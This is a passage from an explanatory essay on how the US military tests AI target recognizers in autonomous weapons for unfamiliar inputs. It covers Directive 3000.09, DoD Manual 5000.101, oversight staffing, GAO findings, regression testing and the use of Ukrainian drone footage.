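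Limits on target type help in a different way. A munition allowed to attack only ZIL-131 trucks can still mistake a milk tanker for one. Limiting it to tanks with visible turrets should protect milk tanker drivers much better, because few civilian vehicles look like such tanks. But the munition will then ignore most of the army's supply trucks, which may be the most important targets.

Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its *operational design domain*. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims apply only within this domain. Limiting where and when a munition is used keeps it out of untested regions, but it can still encounter an unusual vehicle in a tested one.

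Software can enforce some limits more easily than others. A munition can check its position and a clock, and stop searching when it leaves the area or runs out of time. It has no similar instrument to check whether local trucks have new paint. Larwood and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin around the expected operating conditions, but they call validating such domains an open research question.

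### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Several of its requirements concern unfamiliar inputs, though it doesn't use the term "out-of-distribution". Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. They must complete an attack within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must end the attack or request operator input. Commanders must also use them in ways consistent with their testing, which in effect restricts them to tested conditions.

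The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A munition sent to find and destroy any T-72 is therefore autonomous. A drone whose operator picks out one truck is semi-autonomous, even if software flies the last part of the attack.

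Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do some defensive systems supervised by an operator. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. The testing requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

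An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, intended targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive gives no numerical test for a substantial difference. A move from desert to jungle might well qualify. New paint on enemy trucks could affect a recognizer just as much but might not qualify, especially if the original approval assumed that the enemy would use camouflage.

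Software that finds targets for people to attack with separate weapons may fall outside the directive, because the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. Under that approach, a recognizer in an intelligence centre could face some of the same requirements as one inside a missile.

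### The manual on operational testing

Operational tests examine whether a system works for military users in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to run these tests on systems that use AI, and it covers unfamiliar inputs much more directly. It focuses on supervised learning, the method behind most target recognizers, and requires separate sets of data.

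| Data | Available to developers? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Fit the model |
| Validation | Yes | Check learning and adjust settings |
| Test | Yes | Measure what the finished model can and cannot do |
| Independent test | No | Judge performance under operational conditions |

The independent test data must not share any examples with the other sets. They must take account of the training data, include new, "out-of-distribution" examples, and allow for erroneous inputs. Under the manual, this set is also expected to grow over time. A program that followed these rules would have the sequestered test data that most published radar research lacks.

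The rules leave testers a lot of freedom, though. The stated purpose of the out-of-distribution examples is to show robustness in diverse and changing conditions. A tester could meet this purpose by testing only known trucks in fog, without ever showing the recognizer an unknown class. The manual sets no minimum number of unfamiliar examples or required rejection rate. Its suggested measures include how much the test data differ from the training data and whether they contain the combinations of features found in the field, a measure similar to combinatorial coverage.

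The independent data also have to use existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. This makes the tests relevant to the wars planners expect, but it may leave out situations they didn't think of. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

The manual covers the recognizer's users as well as the recognizer. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do outside its expected performance range, and whether they can recognize and respond to unexpected behaviour. For drone operators, that could mean testing how often they notice the error when the recognizer labels a milk tanker a "ZIL-131" with high confidence.

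The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports earlier tests, which engineers run while a system is under development. According to a briefing from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what programs must do, while guidebooks give practitioners detailed advice on how to do it. The guidebook can therefore help a team design a better test, but it doesn't set a pass mark for unknown vehicles. The office responsible for this work acknowledges on the department's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

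### US rules in late 2026

President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. It aims to speed up the adoption of AI and revokes Biden-era guardrails that the administration considers too restrictive (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). According to CSIS, it also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that.

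The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The 2023 directive remains in force until a new version replaces it. The manual on operational testing is a separate Pentagon document, so the memorandum's revocation of presidential guardrails wouldn't automatically cancel it.

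Congress may put some of the rules into law. A Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing. A later administration would find a law harder to change than a directive. Incident reports could also show which kinds of novelty cause failures in use.

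Fewer people are now available to enforce the rules. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He presented the cut as a way to remove duplicated work. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so the tests can continue. But Directive 3000.09 makes the office responsible for setting standards for realistic tests, approving the test plans of major programs, and judging whether the weapons it oversees meet those standards. Under the manual, the office also decides on exceptions for those weapons.

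With its staff cut by about half, the office has less time to ask whether a test's "unfamiliar" examples are difficult enough. A reviewer can confirm in minutes that such examples exist, but must examine the data to find out whether they include close relatives of known vehicles or whether a developer has already seen them. The cut makes weak tests more likely to pass unnoticed, though it doesn't prove that tests have become worse.

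The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found problems with both the Pentagon's policies and how they are followed. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the Pentagon's test policies didn't fully follow leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. In October 2026, GAO reported on AI projects, including some for target recognition and for countering camouflage. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, writes that officials acknowledged not always closely following the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. A written rule is therefore weak evidence that a program has followed it, though this doesn't establish that any particular recognizer missed a required test.

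NATO's 2021 AI strategy is more general than the American manual. Its principle of reliability calls for well-defined uses of AI and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. This closely matches one of the Pentagon's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 repeats. Read narrowly, such a principle wouldn't require testing just outside the defined use, where a recognizer might be shown a milk tanker for the first time. The American manual partly closes that gap by requiring out-of-distribution examples. NATO's strategy also calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which matters most after fielding.

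### Monitoring, retraining and retesting

Once a recognizer is in use, every flight can provide new test data. The manual requires testers to support detecting changes in incoming data promptly and returning to an earlier software version. The directive also requires monitoring to identify changes that call for new tests. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to respond to an alert, including what to do immediately and how to assess its effects.

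Analysts can start by saving every object that the recognizer labels "unknown", but they should also check a random sample of the objects it names. The saved images will include many useful ones, but not the confident mistakes. Suppose a recognizer names 9,000 of 10,000 objects and rejects the other 1,000. If 3% of the names are wrong, 270 mistakes would be missing from the saved images. A random sample of 500 named objects would contain about 15 mistakes, enough to reveal a common problem but perhaps not a rare one.

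Somebody then has to label the images correctly, which is harder in war than on a test range. After a strike, often nobody can get close enough to the vehicle to identify it. An analyst who looks at the same blurry image may make the same mistake as the software, and seeing the software's answer first makes this more likely. Other footage of the vehicle, or a later photo from the ground, can settle some cases. If developers use the software's answers as labels, retraining will reinforce its errors.

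Retraining on the new images can worsen recognition of old classes, which is called *catastrophic forgetting* when the loss is severe. Testers check for this with a *regression test*, in which they run the old and new versions on the same images of the old classes. Overall accuracy is not enough, because it can rise even when one class gets much worse. Suppose there are ten vehicle classes with 100 test images each, and the old version gets 92 right in every class. The new version gets 95 right in nine classes but only 72 in the tenth. Its overall accuracy rises from 92% to 92.7%, but its errors in the tenth class rise from 8 to 28.

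The 3 ÷ *n* bound applies here too. If an army has only 60 independent images of a rare vehicle that the old version classified correctly, and the new version also gets them all right, the new version could still misclassify up to 5% of such images. With only ten images, the bound is about 26%, so the test would provide little evidence of whether the new version recognizes the vehicle less reliably than the old one.

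Testers also need to recheck the rejection threshold, because retraining can move all the scores. If developers have added milk tankers to the training data, testers can no longer use them as unknowns.

These checks take time, but the directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can reprogram a weapon's AI rapidly with new data. Running a new version on stored images may take only minutes, while repeating field trials can take weeks. Returning to the old version is a useful safeguard if the new one behaves badly, though the old version still won't recognize whatever prompted the update.

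### Two million hours of Ukrainian video

Ukraine has more material for this kind of updating than any test range could produce. OCHI, a non-profit system, collects video from more than 15,000 Ukrainian drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of battlefield video since 2022, which developers could use to train AI. At 25 frames a second, that is 180 billion images. They show real vehicles with mud, damage and improvised armour in every season, so they vary much more than pictures of parked tanks on mown grass.

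Counting images greatly overstates the amount of independent evidence. A tank that stays in view for a minute appears in 1,500 frames. If a tester counted each frame as a trial, a minute without errors would support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.2%. But the frames show one tank in one place under the same light, so they are closer to a single trial, and one trial without errors rules out only failure rates above 95%. Testers should at least keep all frames of the same vehicle together, in either the training set or the test set.

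The choice of footage can also mislead. Drone crews film the places where they expect to find the enemy, and they spend more time on vehicles that interest them than on passing vans. Video from near the front may therefore contain thousands of tanks but few school buses, which a drone is more likely to encounter farther back. It also underrepresents vehicles hidden well enough for crews to miss them. Adding another million hours collected in the same way would not correct these imbalances.

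The archive also can't contain an appearance that the enemy hasn't used yet. Two million hours of video recorded by the end of 2024 couldn't include the paint that appeared on Russian trucks in 2026. In a Pacific war, the footage would help with some Russian-made vehicles, but it would contain very little jungle and few Chinese ships.

Testers can still use the archive to measure how quickly new appearances reduce a recognizer's accuracy. They could train a recognizer on video up to a certain date and test it on video from each of the following months, newly labeled by people who haven't seen its answers. If accuracy held up for three months and then fell sharply, commanders would know that an update every six months had been too slow in that war. The recognizer's confidence scores on the later footage would also show whether a drop in confidence would have warned operators that accuracy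 had fallen.
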